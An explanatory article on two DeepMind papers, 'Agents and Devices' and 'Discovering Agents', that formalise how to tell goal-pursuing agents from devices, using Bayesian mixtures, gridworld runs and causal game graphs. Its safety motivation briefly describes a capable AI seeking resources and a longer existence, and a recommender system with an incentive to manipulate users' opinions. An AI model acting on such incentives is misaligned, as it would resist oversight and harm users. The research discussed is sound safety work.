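# Google DeepMind's formal accounts of agency: "Agents and Devices" and "Discovering Agents"

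## The question and the ideas both papers build on

An agent, here, is a system that acts to bring about some outcome. A dog chasing a ball is an agent, but the ball is not. People make this distinction easily, but it is hard to state as a rule, and harder to apply to software whose inner workings nobody wrote by hand. How could an observer tell whether a system pursues a goal? Two papers led by researchers at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory now named Google DeepMind, give mathematical answers.

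*Agents and Devices* (2018) treats the question as one of prediction. An observer watches what a system does and asks whether a goal or a plain rule from inputs to outputs predicts it better. *Discovering Agents* (2022) treats it as one of cause and effect. An experimenter changes what the system's actions lead to and checks whether its way of choosing actions changes too. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg wrote the 2018 paper, which came out of discussions at a 2016 workshop on conceptions of agency. McGill was at the University of Sussex and the other two were at DeepMind. Of the 2022 paper's authors, Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt were at DeepMind, Matt MacDermott was at Imperial College London, and Sebastian Farquhar had begun the work at DeepMind but was by then at the University of Oxford. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published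 a version of the 2022 paper in 2023.

The wish for a formal answer came, at least for the second paper, from a worry about safety. In a forum post also titled *Discovering Agents*, Kenton wrote that DeepMind's alignment team was particularly concerned about agents pursuing a goal their designers do not want. The paper itself mentions two dangers. Behaviour that serves a goal well in the conditions the designers had in mind can go badly wrong outside them. And many quite different goals are easier to reach with more resources and a longer life, so a capable agent may seek both, whatever its final aim. (Orseau and colleagues do not discuss safety. The practical use they suggest for their test is designing environments in which artificial agents can "thrive as agents".)

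A narrower reason came from diagrams of training setups, which Everitt and others had been drawing to work out what a system would have an incentive to influence. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the laboratory's announcement of the work, describes these diagrams as a way to spot risks before anyone trains the agent. But whoever draws one has to decide which part of the system is the agent, and modellers often assumed an answer. A mistake there undermines their conclusions about incentives.

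### Dennett's stances

Both papers draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who approached the question by asking how people predict a system's behavior. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies. The physical stance means predicting a system from its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does who knows what will happen if the pot stays on the burner. The design stance means assuming that the system will work as its maker intended, whatever it is made of. Almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Orseau and colleagues leave this stance out. The intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

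*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing about its nerves or past training. The paper also discusses chess computers. By then, the best were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, but an opponent could still predict their moves fairly well by working out what the best move would be.

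An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. Dennett supposes that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and he correctly predicts that it will not move. He answers that the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit. A description should therefore include a goal only if the goal improves the predictions, and "Agents and Devices" (2018) expresses this idea mathematically.

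Orseau and colleagues take up three of Dennett's cases and update the last. One is a falling stone, which follows a parabola. The physical description is clearly better here because Newton's laws give the path directly, while saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it takes that path and not some other.

A thermostat can be described about equally simply by a rule or by a goal, so neither description has much of an advantage. The rule "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" maps input to output, and "Agents and Devices" calls a system described this way a device. The goal is "Make sure the temperature is close to the setting."

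The third case is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. This neural network takes in a board position and outputs a move, and it plays at a high level even without the full program's search through possible continuations. It is entirely reactive. Yet a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of Go" takes one line. On this view, agency does not require inner deliberation, because a goal may still be the best way for an observer to describe a system that does not look ahead.

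The one line is easy to write down, but to get a prediction out of it, an observer has to work out which moves win, and a poor player cannot. Orseau and colleagues accept that whether something is an agent or a device is therefore relative to the observer, because it depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can apply each stance. "Agents and Devices" borrows its stances from Dennett but leans toward a reading he wanted to discourage, on which a thing is a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. Dennett grants that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but he holds that its success or failure, once adopted, is a perfectly objective fact.

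### Inferring a goal from behaviour

To describe goals mathematically, both papers use two notions from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The rule may involve chance, in which case it gives a probability for each action. A utility function scores outcomes by how much the supposed agent wants them (it is usually called a "reward function" in reinforcement learning). The usual problem is to work forward from a given utility function and environment to find the policy that collects the most utility.

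Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, if a woman walks past a nearby café every morning to reach one farther away, the method infers that she prefers the farther one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: modelling how humans and animals learn, and giving an artificial system a reward function that will make it behave well in some domain.

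She might instead like the walk. Her behaviour fits both explanations, and this ambiguity is general. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed", since several reward functions may lead to the same best policy. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere. Every behaviour is then optimal, because none earns more than another.

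A deeper problem for the question of agency is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes there is a goal to find. Applied to the falling stone, it will return one, such as a utility of 1 for every point on the parabola and 0 elsewhere. Later work has loosened other assumptions but kept this one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, drops the assumption that people act to optimise anything and treats their actions only as an indication of their goals, but it still assumes that they have goals. Orseau and colleagues say that inverse reinforcement learning does not tell us whether to class a system as an agent or a device, so they compare the goal-based description it gives with one that involves no goals.

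### Comparing two hypotheses

The comparison uses Bayes' rule, which turns the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data into a probability for the hypothesis itself. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can move either toward its charging dock or away from it, and an observer sees four moves, all toward the dock. One hypothesis is that it is heading for the dock and goes the right way 90% of the time. The other is that it picks a direction at random. The probabilities they gave to the four moves are:

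- heading for the dock: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.656
- random: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.063

If the observer thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, the probability that the machine is heading for the dock is now 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.063), or about 91%. If the machine then makes a fifth move, away from the dock, that probability drops to about 68%, because such a move has a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second.

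Products of many probabilities soon become tiny, so people work with the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a hypothesis gave to what happened. A lower value means the hypothesis predicted better. With natural logarithms, the total for the four moves is 0.42 under the dock hypothesis and 2.77 under the random one. The values for each move add up, so the fifth move adds 2.30 to the first total and 0.69 to the second. A difference of 2.35 between two totals, as after four moves, means that one hypothesis gave the data about ten times the probability that the other did.

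This arithmetic also puts numbers on Dennett's complaint about the lectern, because goals that can be made to fit any behaviour score no better than the random rule. One example is the utility function that is zero everywhere. In the 2018 paper's model, an agent chooses evenly among equally good actions, so an agent with this utility function moves toward the dock half the time, just as the random rule predicts. Another example is a goal constructed after the event to reward exactly the four moves that the machine made. It fits perfectly, but there are sixteen possible sequences of four moves, each with its own such goal, and an observer with no reason to favour one beforehand must give each a weight of 1/16. The goal therefore scores 1 × 1/16, or about 0.063, the same as the random rule.

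### Causal graphs and game graphs

The ideas so far apply to behaviour that an observer only watches. *Discovering Agents* uses causal graphs to describe what happens when someone intervenes. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), members of the Causal Incentives Working Group (researchers at DeepMind and several universities), introduce these graphs in their tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* with an example about rain, a sprinkler and a lawn. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly causes the second. A causes B if intervening from outside to change A would change B, and A is a direct cause if B would still change with every other variable held fixed.

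An example with invented numbers shows why watching is not enough. Suppose three weeks in ten are wet, and the gardener, Mr Jones, runs his sprinkler only in the dry weeks. Grass that gets water from either source is green with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. A neighbour who keeps a record finds green grass 90% of the time whether the sprinkler is on or off, because it is off only in the rainy weeks. The sprinkler therefore appears to make no difference. If the neighbour intervenes and shuts it off every week, whatever the weather, the grass is green with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the neighbour forces it on every week, the probability is 0.9, so intervening reveals the arrow from sprinkler to grass.

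So far, Mr Jones's habit has been a fixed probability of watering given rain. A game graph treats watering as something he chooses. It sorts the variables into decisions (squares), utilities (diamonds) and chance events (circles), and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when making it. Researchers also call a game graph with a single agent a causal influence diagram. In Mr Jones's graph, the sprinkler is a square with a dotted arrow from the rain, and a diamond represents his utility, for example 1 for green grass, minus 0.1 whenever he pays for water. The graph doesn't specify his policy, the rule he uses to decide whether to water. Solving the graph means finding the policy with the highest expected utility. His expected utility is 0.8 if he waters every week, 0.34 if he never waters, 0.31 if he waters only in wet weeks, and 0.83 if he waters only in dry weeks, so the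 best policy is what he already does.

Mr Jones differs from a sprinkler on a timer because he waters the grass for the benefit it brings. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a 2023 post for the same working group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues remark that he likely would not water the grass if it did not need water. The timer would still turn the sprinkler on.

Kenton and colleagues show that a plausible choice of which nodes to draw as squares can mislead. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward, so the system as a whole steers the world toward reward. Because the critic's objective is accuracy, an analyst might reasonably draw its prediction as the only decision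 and the actor's choice as a chance event. The analyst then looks for variables on a path from the decision to the utility to see what the system has an incentive to control. Neither the state nor the reward lies on such a path in this graph, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the system is not trying to influence either.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this in private correspondence in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis altogether. Kenton and colleagues attribute the problem to the graph, which doesn't represent the actor as a second agent. Correcting the graph only partly solves the problem, because the existing definition of an incentive covers one agent and the corrected graph has two. They leave a definition for several agents to later work. A coarser graph that treats the system as a single agent correctly shows the incentive to control the state and the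 reward.

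## Agents and Devices (2018): which explanation predicts the behaviour better?

The observer of the robot vacuum cleaner compared one goal with one rule, but in practice there are many of each to consider. Orseau and colleagues put all the candidate rules in one group and all the candidate goals in another, and give each member of a group a weight. A group's prediction is the weighted average of its members' predictions, which statisticians call a mixture. Whether a system counts as an agent or a device depends on which mixture predicted its behaviour better.

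### The two mixtures

At each time step the system receives an input and returns an output. A device is any function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next output. M_d stands for the probability that the device mixture gave to everything the system did. To calculate it, an observer takes the probability each device gave to those outputs, multiplies it by the device's weight, and adds up the results. (Orseau and colleagues present devices as the counterpart of Dennett's physical stance. There is no physics in a rule from inputs to outputs, though, and it looks closer to the design stance.)

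Predicting behaviour from a goal takes more work, because it requires working out how to pursue the goal. A utility function and a model of the environment determine the value of each action, which is its expected immediate utility plus its expected later utility, with later utility counting for less. A perfectly rational agent always takes an action with the highest value. Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues add an error rate, ε. The agent takes a highest-value action with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of the others at random, each with equal probability.

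Nobody knows ε beforehand, so they average over every value from 0 to 1, treating all of them as equally likely. The average has an exact formula. Suppose there are four possible actions, exactly one of which is best at each step, and the system makes T moves, K of them best for the goal in question. That goal then gives the moves a probability of

(1/3)^(T − K) × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, K)

where C(T, K) is the number of ways to pick K things out of T. If all of ten moves were best, the probability is 1/11. With one mistake among the ten it is 1/3 × 1/11 × 1/10, or 1/330. The weighted average over all the goals is M_g.

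Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

### Ten moves in a corridor

"Agents and Devices" tests this in a gridworld, a maze of square cells in which a yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right. Red, green, blue and magenta balloons sit at fixed places. Each of the four balloons is a candidate goal with a weight of 1/4. Under each goal, reaching that balloon earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

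A device, by contrast, responds only to its own last move and the kind of cell directly ahead in that direction, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 possible contexts. A device without randomness is a table with one action for each context, and there are 4^24 such tables, about 280 trillion. The device mixture also allows for random departures from the table, and averaging over it again gives a simple formula. If the system has been in a context N times and took a certain action n of those times, the predicted probability that it takes that action the next time it is in that context is (n + 1)/(N + 4). This probability starts at 1/4 and rises to 2/5, 3/6 and so on if the system keeps taking the same action.

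Here is an invented run to which the paper's formulas apply. The triangle, already facing up, takes five steps up a corridor and meets a wall. It then takes five steps to the right and stops one cell short of the magenta balloon. The other three balloons are behind it. The device mixture gives these moves the following probabilities:

- up, with an empty cell ahead, five times: 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 1/56
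- right, with a wall ahead, once: 1/4
- right, with an empty cell ahead, four times: 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 = 1/35

In the paper's factorial notation, this is (3!5!/8!)(3!1!/4!)(3!4!/7!) = 1/7840, or about 0.00013. On the agent side, all ten moves were best for reaching the magenta balloon, so that goal gives them a probability of 1/11. Multiplying by the goal's weight of 1/4 gives 1/44, or about 0.023. Every move was a mistake for the other three goals, which together add about a millionth. P(agent) is therefore 0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.00013), or about 0.99.

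The goal predicts the moves better because an observer has only one error rate to learn for the whole run. After a few good moves, the observer can confidently predict all the later ones, including the turn at the corner. With a table, the observer goes back to giving the next move a probability of 1/4 in each new context.

### Six trajectories

Orseau and colleagues moved the triangle along six paths and calculated the negative log-likelihood of each under both mixtures. Lower is better.

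| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, narrowly |

On the straight path, the agent mixture gave the moves more than 900 times the probability that the device mixture did. On the roundabout route, the ratio was nearly 100,000, even though the route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps.

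The wall-following result is less clear-cut than it looks from the numbers. "Agents and Devices" admits that it is tempting to describe this path by the goal "it wants to avoid walls", but answers that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" covers it without any intentions. That may well be so, but the experiment did not compare the two explanations, because avoiding walls was not one of its four goals. The rule only had to predict the path better than goals that nobody would have proposed for it.

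In the fifth run the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. No single goal fits this, and the ordinary agent mixture scores 92.1, much worse than the device mixture. The 30.3 in the table comes from adding the switching prior, which allows an agent to change its goal at any time. The probability of a change at step t is 1/(t + 1), so changes become less likely as the run goes on. A change at step 20 adds ln 21 + ln 4, or about 4.4, to the negative log-likelihood, which is small compared with the 62 saved here. The formula for the error rate does not combine well with switching, so for this run Orseau and colleagues average over 50 fixed error rates instead. They took the idea of switching from psychological research on how people infer others' intentions, which found that people often assume a change of mind partway through. With this prior,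 two observers who see the same moves can reach opposite conclusions if only one of them allows for changes of mind.

P(agent) does not show whether either explanation predicts well. In the random run, both mixtures did slightly worse than guessing evenly among the four actions, which gives a negative log-likelihood of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, over 100 steps. The formula still puts the probability of a device at 92%, because it allows only two answers, agent or device. The failure of both explanations is visible only in the two likelihoods themselves.

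### Short programs and free planning

Four goals and a small family of tables are enough for a demonstration, but for a general definition, Orseau and colleagues consider a mixture of all devices that a computer program can describe. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. This is a variant of a scheme that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. If some program of ℓ bits describes the system correctly, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that program's by more than ℓ bits, however long the observation lasts. The observer's initial bias therefore matters less and less. The same method can assign weights to goals.

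However, a program that takes a goal and works out the best action is also a device. So for any agent, some device behaves the same way, and its description is only as long as the goal plus the planning program. The planning program is the same for every agent, so a goal's lead over the devices has a fixed limit, no matter how much evidence comes in.

With enough data, a system that pursues a goal may even be classified as a device. Suppose the system errs on one move in ten, in some regular pattern. The agent mixture treats the errors as random, so its prediction loss is about 0.63 bits per move. A program that contains both the planner and the pattern predicts every move and has no loss. If that program is 1,000 bits longer than the goal, it becomes the better explanation after about 1,600 moves, although the system still pursues its goal on nine moves out of ten.

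Orseau and colleagues propose weighting the devices by the speed prior instead, which penalises a program for its computing time as well as its length. A device that contains a planner then gets a lower weight, because planning takes many steps, while the agent mixture is not penalised for its planning. But this can favour agents too much. Any device can be redescribed as an agent whose goal is to do what that device does, so if devices are penalised heavily for computing time, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest an extra penalty on goals, for example a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) in place of 2^(−ℓ).

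The penalty is effective against goals that merely restate the behaviour. A goal that rewards exactly the ten moves in the corridor takes about 20 bits to write down, two for each move. With the ordinary weight it would do as well as guessing, but with the doubled exponent it does about a million times worse than that. The paper gives no argument for doubling the exponent rather than tripling it. The penalty also applies to goals that a system really does pursue, so a system with a complicated aim may be classed as a device because its aim takes long to describe. The experiments used none of this weighting, as their goals were four balloons. How an observer should search through the possible goals of an unfamiliar system is still an open question.

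### Trivial goals and false beliefs

Although a constant reward makes whatever the system does optimal, it predicts the behaviour no better here than it did for the vacuum cleaner. When all four actions are equally good, the 2018 formula gives ten moves a probability of (1/4)^10 × 1/11, which is one eleventh of the probability from pure guessing. (The factor of 1/11 comes from averaging over error rates for an agent that cannot make errors.) The magenta goal gave the ten moves in the corridor a probability about a million times higher.

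Mistaken agents are a harder case. Suppose somebody moves the magenta balloon behind the triangle before the triangle starts, and the triangle, still expecting the balloon around the corner, makes the same ten moves as before. A human onlooker who knew about the switch would see an agent with a false belief. In the formula, every move is now an error for all four goals, so M_g falls to about 0.0000015. M_d does not change, so P(agent) drops from 0.99 to about 0.01.

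Real agents often go wrong like this. Someone who has left her keys in her coat may search the kitchen because she believes they are there. Under the intentional stance, we would easily predict her search, because we attribute beliefs to her as well as desires. An error rate, by contrast, makes all the wrong actions equally likely. The general theory in the 2018 paper allows for some ignorance, since the agent's model of its environment may be uncertain and may improve with experience. But the mixture is only over goals, so an observer has to supply the agent's beliefs and cannot infer them from its behaviour.

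### Small choices and lucky rocks

In "Discovering Agents", Kenton and colleagues interpret the 2018 definition in terms of compression: a system is an agent if its behaviour has a shorter description once one knows its objective. One of their two objections is that if the system only makes a single choice between two options, there is nothing to compress, because any policy already has a very short description.

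Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between left and right in the same situation, and the two candidate goals are going left and going right. If it goes right k times out of n, the device mixture and the agent mixture both give the sequence a probability of k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. P(agent) therefore always stays at one half, even if the system goes right a thousand times in a row, because "it always goes right" and "it wants to go right" predict the same behaviour.

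Their other objection concerns a rock that happens to be just the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfectly placed to reduce the flow of water, but only by accident, and a method based solely on what a system actually does may mistake it for an agent. A sensible prior would favour the device here, because "it stays where it is" is about as short as a rule can be, but this does not solve the problem for every accidental fit. A simple machine whose rule was to go straight ahead and turn right at walls would also make the ten moves in the corridor. The test would classify that machine as an agent with 99% confidence, because the corridor happens to lead to a balloon. A longer run through other corridors would probably show that it is a device. Kenton and colleagues prefer to change what the system's actions lead to and see whether it adapts.

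### Every system can be read as having a goal

Simon McGregor, who signed the 2018 paper as Simon McGregor McGill, later returned to the question with two other colleagues and reached a conclusion that raises a difficulty for that paper. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, but not what is inside it. The observer in the 2018 paper knows far less, because it sees only a single run. The theorist attributes a goal and beliefs to the system together by describing an imaginary environment that sometimes produces a success signal. The supposed goal is for success to occur at least once. The environment represents only what the system supposedly believes, so it need not resemble the real one. An attribution is permissible if the system's policy is optimal in the imaginary environment.

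On these terms every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, such as when success is impossible in the environment and all policies are therefore equally good. (*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes a similar observation about causal models, where every ordinary variable counts as an agent if its utility function is constant.) A stricter test would require an environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one, but McGregor and colleagues show that this rules out very little. The systems that pass are exactly the deterministic ones, those that never act at random.

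The proof is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025). A policy that involves chance is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is an average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so the random policy is never the only best one. For a deterministic policy, the paper constructs an environment where the system has a 3/4 probability of success at each step while it follows the policy, but can no longer succeed after a single departure. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs at the first step fails with probability 1/4, and one that departs at the third step fails with probability 1/64. Every other policy therefore has some chance of failing, though it may be small. This construction gives even a falling stone a goal, along with the belief that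 it could no longer succeed if it left its parabola.

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cite the 2018 paper as an approach that has to overcome it. In the companion paper, they write that their work calls into question whether this approach can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. That seems too strong as a refutation of "Agents and Devices". The theorem does defeat the idea that agents are the systems whose behaviour is optimal for something. But the 2018 method scores a goal by how well it predicts behaviour, with a penalty for complexity, and the made-to-order environment contains the entire policy, so it is at least as long as the rule it replaces. The argument then depends mainly on the priors, which are the most arbitrary part of the 2018 paper.

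Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet provide a way to judge which attributions are better. They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, meaning the best that a system can do with limited memory or other resources.

They have begun to address this by asking how the attributed beliefs should change as the system gains experience. For a system without such limits, the beliefs can always follow Bayes' rule, but the system must also assume that it has not succeeded yet. Suppose that nine times out of ten it succeeds at once and ends up in room X, that otherwise it fails and ends up in room Y, and that it cannot tell the rooms apart. It should act as though it were in Y, because in X it has nothing left to gain. An observer would then attribute to it the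 belief that it is in Y, which is usually false.

Both results fail when memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues adapt a classic puzzle about an absent-minded driver who has to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether they have already passed an exit. If the driver turns off at each exit with probability p, the chance of taking the right exit is (1 − p) × p, which is highest at p = 1/2. The only optimal policy for a driver with no memory is therefore to toss a coin at every exit, so a non-deterministic policy can be the only optimal one for a goal. The beliefs that come with this goal also do not update in the way just described.

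## Discovering Agents (2022–2023): does the policy change when the consequences change?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions affect the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it does not count as an agent.

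The firm will adapt only if it learns of the change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), a later paper that adopts the definition, includes this condition in its wording, saying that agents would adapt if they were aware of the difference. It also calls the definition functional, meaning that it concerns what a system does, not whether the system experiences anything.

### Mechanism variables

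An ordinary causal graph has a node for each action and each outcome, but none for the policy or for the way the world responds to an action. Kenton and colleagues add these in a second layer, where each ordinary variable gets a mechanism variable that fixes how it depends on its causes. In Mr Jones's garden, the mechanism variable for the sprinkler is his watering policy, and the one for the grass is how the grass responds to water. If Mr Jones knows that someone has sown grass that needs less water, he will probably water less. MacDermott and colleagues therefore draw an arrow from the grass's mechanism variable to his policy.

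Researchers who use causal models in machine learning usually assume there are no such arrows, so changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. For example, moving a weather station up a mountain changes its readings, but not the law that relates temperature to altitude. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption because they are looking for mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms.

### A mouse on ice

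Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy. The mouse lands on the square it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it does not. Its chances are:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
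- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

So the mouse goes right. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse goes left. An arrow therefore runs from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy.

The mouse's policy also depends on the ice. If the cheese is back on the right but the floor is so slippery that the mouse lands where it chose only a quarter of the time, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.30 and choosing left with probability 0.70. The mouse does best to choose left, which gives an arrow from the ice to the policy. A smaller change would not have revealed this arrow. If the mouse lands where it chose with probability 0.6, choosing right still succeeds more often (0.58 against 0.42), so the mouse has no reason to change its policy.

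The experimenter must also give the mouse a chance to learn about the change. Suppose the mouse plays repeatedly until it settles on a policy. If the experimenter moves the cheese in only one round, the mouse cannot adjust, because it learns only from earlier rounds. This is an intervention on an ordinary variable. An intervention on the mechanism changes where the cheese tends to be in every round, so the mouse can learn from it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which introduced the kind of model that Kenton and colleagues adapt, calls the first kind of intervention post-policy and the second pre-policy.

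This mouse has one choice between two options. In that case, the 2018 formula stays at a probability of one half no matter how long the observer watches. In "Discovering Agents", a single change of direction is informative.

### Terminal edges

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese. The experimenter separates the two by breaking links in the causal chain from the mouse's choice to its position to the cheese.

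If someone hands the mouse a piece of cheese with probability 0.5 wherever it lands, its position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, and a more slippery floor gives it no reason to change its policy. The arrow from the ice disappears, which shows that position mattered only as a means. The arrow from the cheese trivially remains under the same kind of check, because the cheese leads to nothing further in the graph.

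If that link is restored and the earlier one is broken, the mouse lands on the right side 50% of the time whatever it chooses. Its chance of getting the cheese is again 0.5 for either choice, even when the cheese moves. The mouse has no reason to respond to the move, so the arrow from the cheese disappears as well.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms a terminal edge if, like the arrow from the cheese, it remains when the valued variable stops affecting anything else and vanishes when the choice stops having effects. The second requirement excludes systems that respond for no purpose. For example, a clockwork mouse could be wired to the machine that places the cheese so that it always turns toward the likelier side. It would fail the requirement because it would keep turning that way even on a floor where its choice made no difference.

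A living mouse might also fail this test. If it kept turning toward the cheese out of habit, even when this achieved nothing, the test would not distinguish it from the clockwork mouse.

### From experiments to a game graph

Two algorithms turn these checks into a general procedure. Algorithm 1 goes through every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanism variables. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 pairs. For each pair, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, sets one variable to different values and sees whether the other responds. If it responds under at least one setting of the remaining variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first variable to the second. It then repeats the comparison with the relevant links broken to find which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

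Kenton guessed, in the comments on his and his colleagues' forum post, that the algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But for each pair, the algorithm may also have to try every combination of values for the variables it holds fixed, and ten two-valued variables have 1,024 combinations.

Algorithm 2 turns the result into a game graph. A variable whose mechanism has an incoming terminal edge is a decision, and one whose mechanism has an outgoing terminal edge is a utility. Everything else is a chance event. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect, directly or through one another, belong to the same agent. In the mouse's case, the only terminal edge runs from the cheese's mechanism to the policy, so the choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance event. If no mechanism responds to any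 other, the graph contains no agent at all. (A third algorithm goes the other way and works out the arrows between mechanisms from a game graph.)

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the correct game graph if five assumptions hold:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one group joined by causal paths, with at least one of each, and the groups of different agents do not overlap.
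- Agents play perfectly. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent takes it into account and maximises its expected utility in every situation, given what the others do.
- An agent with several equally good policies picks among them in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, or not depend on them at all.

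Kenton and colleagues single out the first assumption as troublesome and call the rest "more benign", which seems generous. Animals and trained networks do not maximise expected utility in every situation, and nobody can make real customers respond to prices in any way the experiment requires. The theorem also relies heavily on the fourth assumption, since Algorithm 2 identifies decisions by the terminal edges which that assumption concerns. The proof then only has to show that rational agents' decisions produce such edges.

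Weaker conditions are enough if the algorithms are allowed to mislabel some other variables as decisions. They will still find a decision if the model includes an outcome the decision is meant to influence, if that outcome matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and if the experimenter can make an intervention that changes the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

The 2022 abstract describes the method as discovering agents "from empirical data". The journal version's abstract, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Neither version reports a test on a trained system. Kenton and colleagues support the method with theorems and thought experiments, in which they work out how ideal agents would respond. In the discussion under their post, Everitt agreed that nobody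 can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. For Everitt, the main value is that the experiment could be run in principle, which gives otherwise informal arguments about agents something definite to refer to.

### Two diagrams corrected

One of the thought experiments is about the actor-critic system again. Paul Christiano worried that a reasonable-looking graph of this system, with the critic as the only agent, hides the system's influence on its own reward. Algorithm 1 would reveal the missing agent.

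Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 5 for one action and 3 for another, so the actor takes the first. The experimenter then changes the environment so that the first action brings a reward of only 1. If the critic's predictions are held at 5 and 3, the actor keeps taking the first action, because it responds only to the predictions. If the actor's policy is held fixed instead, the critic still lowers its prediction for the first action, because a prediction of 5 would now give a squared error of (1 − 5)², or 16. If both can adapt, the critic lowers that prediction to 1 and the actor switches to the second action.

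The critic's policy responds directly to changes in the environment, while the actor's responds to them only through the critic. The terminal edges link the actor's choice to the predicted reward of the chosen action, and the critic's predictions to their accuracy. These links form two separate groups, so the actor and the critic are two agents.

The other correction is to *Agent Incentives*, an earlier paper by Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021). They considered a system that chooses posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. Posts can change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions. For instance, it might stir up strong emotions if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. They proposed instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences.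 In the graph of this design, no path from the posts to the utility passes through the user's changed opinions, so they concluded that the incentive to manipulate was gone.

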